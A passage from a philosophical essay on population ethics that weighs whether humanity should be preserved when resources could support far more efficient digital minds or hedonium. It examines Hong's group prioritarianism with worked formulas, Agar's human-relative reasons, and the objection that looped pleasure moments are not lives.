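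Even the strict view protects people now alive more than it protects the survival of humanity. Hong (2024) points out in *Group prioritarianism* that the strict view gives no more reason to create new humans than to create new digital minds. It forbids killing people to make room for machines, but there would be nothing to regret under this view if everyone now alive lived out a good life and chose digital successors over children. Barnett treats the wish to keep the species going as a separate view and rejects it because it favours one species over others.

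Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, also see no loss when a happy mind doesn't exist. Pearce, a negative utilitarian, writes on his website HedWeb that this view doesn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to make utilitronium. The view would give less reason to spare present-day humans, because they still suffer.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, Nicholas Agar argues that humans have moral reasons of their own to oppose creating beings with more status, power or potential for wellbeing than themselves, because those beings' claims on scarce resources might override human ones. Since these reasons are relative to humans, Agar can accept that a universe without humans would contain more welfare and still think that humans should prevent it. States reason in a similar way when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners.

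Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They add that if closeness justifies the preference, a digital colleague may have a stronger claim than a human stranger on the other side of the world. A rule that favours biological humans would be even harder to defend in the case of an upload of a human friend.

### Counting groups

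Hong looks for a theory on which only welfare matters but humans are still kept, and shows that this is hard to find. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. Replacing the human with them raises total and average welfare. It also improves the outcome on prioritarian views, which give more weight to the worse off, because each new mind has a better life than the human it replaced. Repeating this until no humans remain therefore appears to lead to the best outcome.

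Group prioritarianism blocks this by giving extra weight to the welfare of worse-off groups. Hong applies a function g, which rises more slowly as a group's total welfare grows, to each group and adds the results:

overall good = g(welfare of super-beneficiaries) + g(welfare of humans)

If g is the square root and super-beneficiaries are k times as efficient as humans, the best human share of resources is 1/(k + 1). For k = 1,000 it is about 0.1%, and for k = 10,000 it is about 0.01%, the same share as in policy C. If r is 0.1, so that k is 10, it is 9%. If g is a logarithm instead, humans should get about half of the resources, however inefficient they are.

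The square-root version protects humans less than it seems to. The overall good is √(k + 1) when resources are divided in the best way and √k when super-beneficiaries get everything. For k = 1,000, removing humans lowers the overall good by only 0.05%, so almost any other consideration could outweigh the loss. The logarithm protects them too strongly, because any outcome that leaves a group with no welfare counts as infinitely bad.

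Hong also has to decide what counts as a group. His theory becomes total utilitarianism if everyone forms a single group, and ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a group. He thinks the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in wellbeing. Uploads would be difficult to classify because they have human minds but could need as few resources as some machines. Hong begins by assuming that sacrificing humanity would be wrong, so his theory shows that someone who cares only about welfare can consistently believe this, but it gives little independent reason to believe it.

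### Pleasure without lives

The formula might also overestimate what hedonium is worth. The forum post *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that the most efficient way to produce pleasure may involve nothing like a happy life. A computer could simulate the moment when a man's girlfriend accepts his proposal and repeat it forever, without simulating the relationship that led to it. Or it could run countless copies of a butterfly enjoying nectar.

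A designer who maximises pleasure per joule might give up friendship early. If 100 simulated people live alone, each needs to represent only simple things such as trees and rocks. If they all know one another, there are 4,950 pairs, and each person has to keep track of 99 others. Unless company makes them much happier, the designer may prefer to keep them apart.

If only happy lives have value, a universe of looped moments is worth nothing. In Bostrom's preserve scenario, all the value would then be in the Milky Way, and the hundred billion galaxies of hedonium would be wasted. Policy C would likewise waste 99.99% of all resources if the super-beneficiaries were hedonium, though humans would still live very well on the remaining 0.01%.

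A utilitarian could reply that pleasure may require a continuing self with beliefs and plans, so the most efficient minds would still have lives. The post calls this implausible and beside the point. Someone who would reject the looped moments even if they did feel good cares about more than pleasure, whatever consciousness turns out to require. This is a good argument against anyone who finds looped bliss worthless, but it can't persuade a hedonist who is content with it.

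The objection applies more to hedonium than to purpose-built minds with friends and projects of their own. Anyone who thinks welfare requires a life should therefore calculate r by comparing humans with the most efficient mind that has a life, which would make r higher. The loss from filling the universe with human descendants would then be smaller, but it would disappear only if no designed life could be more efficient than a human one.
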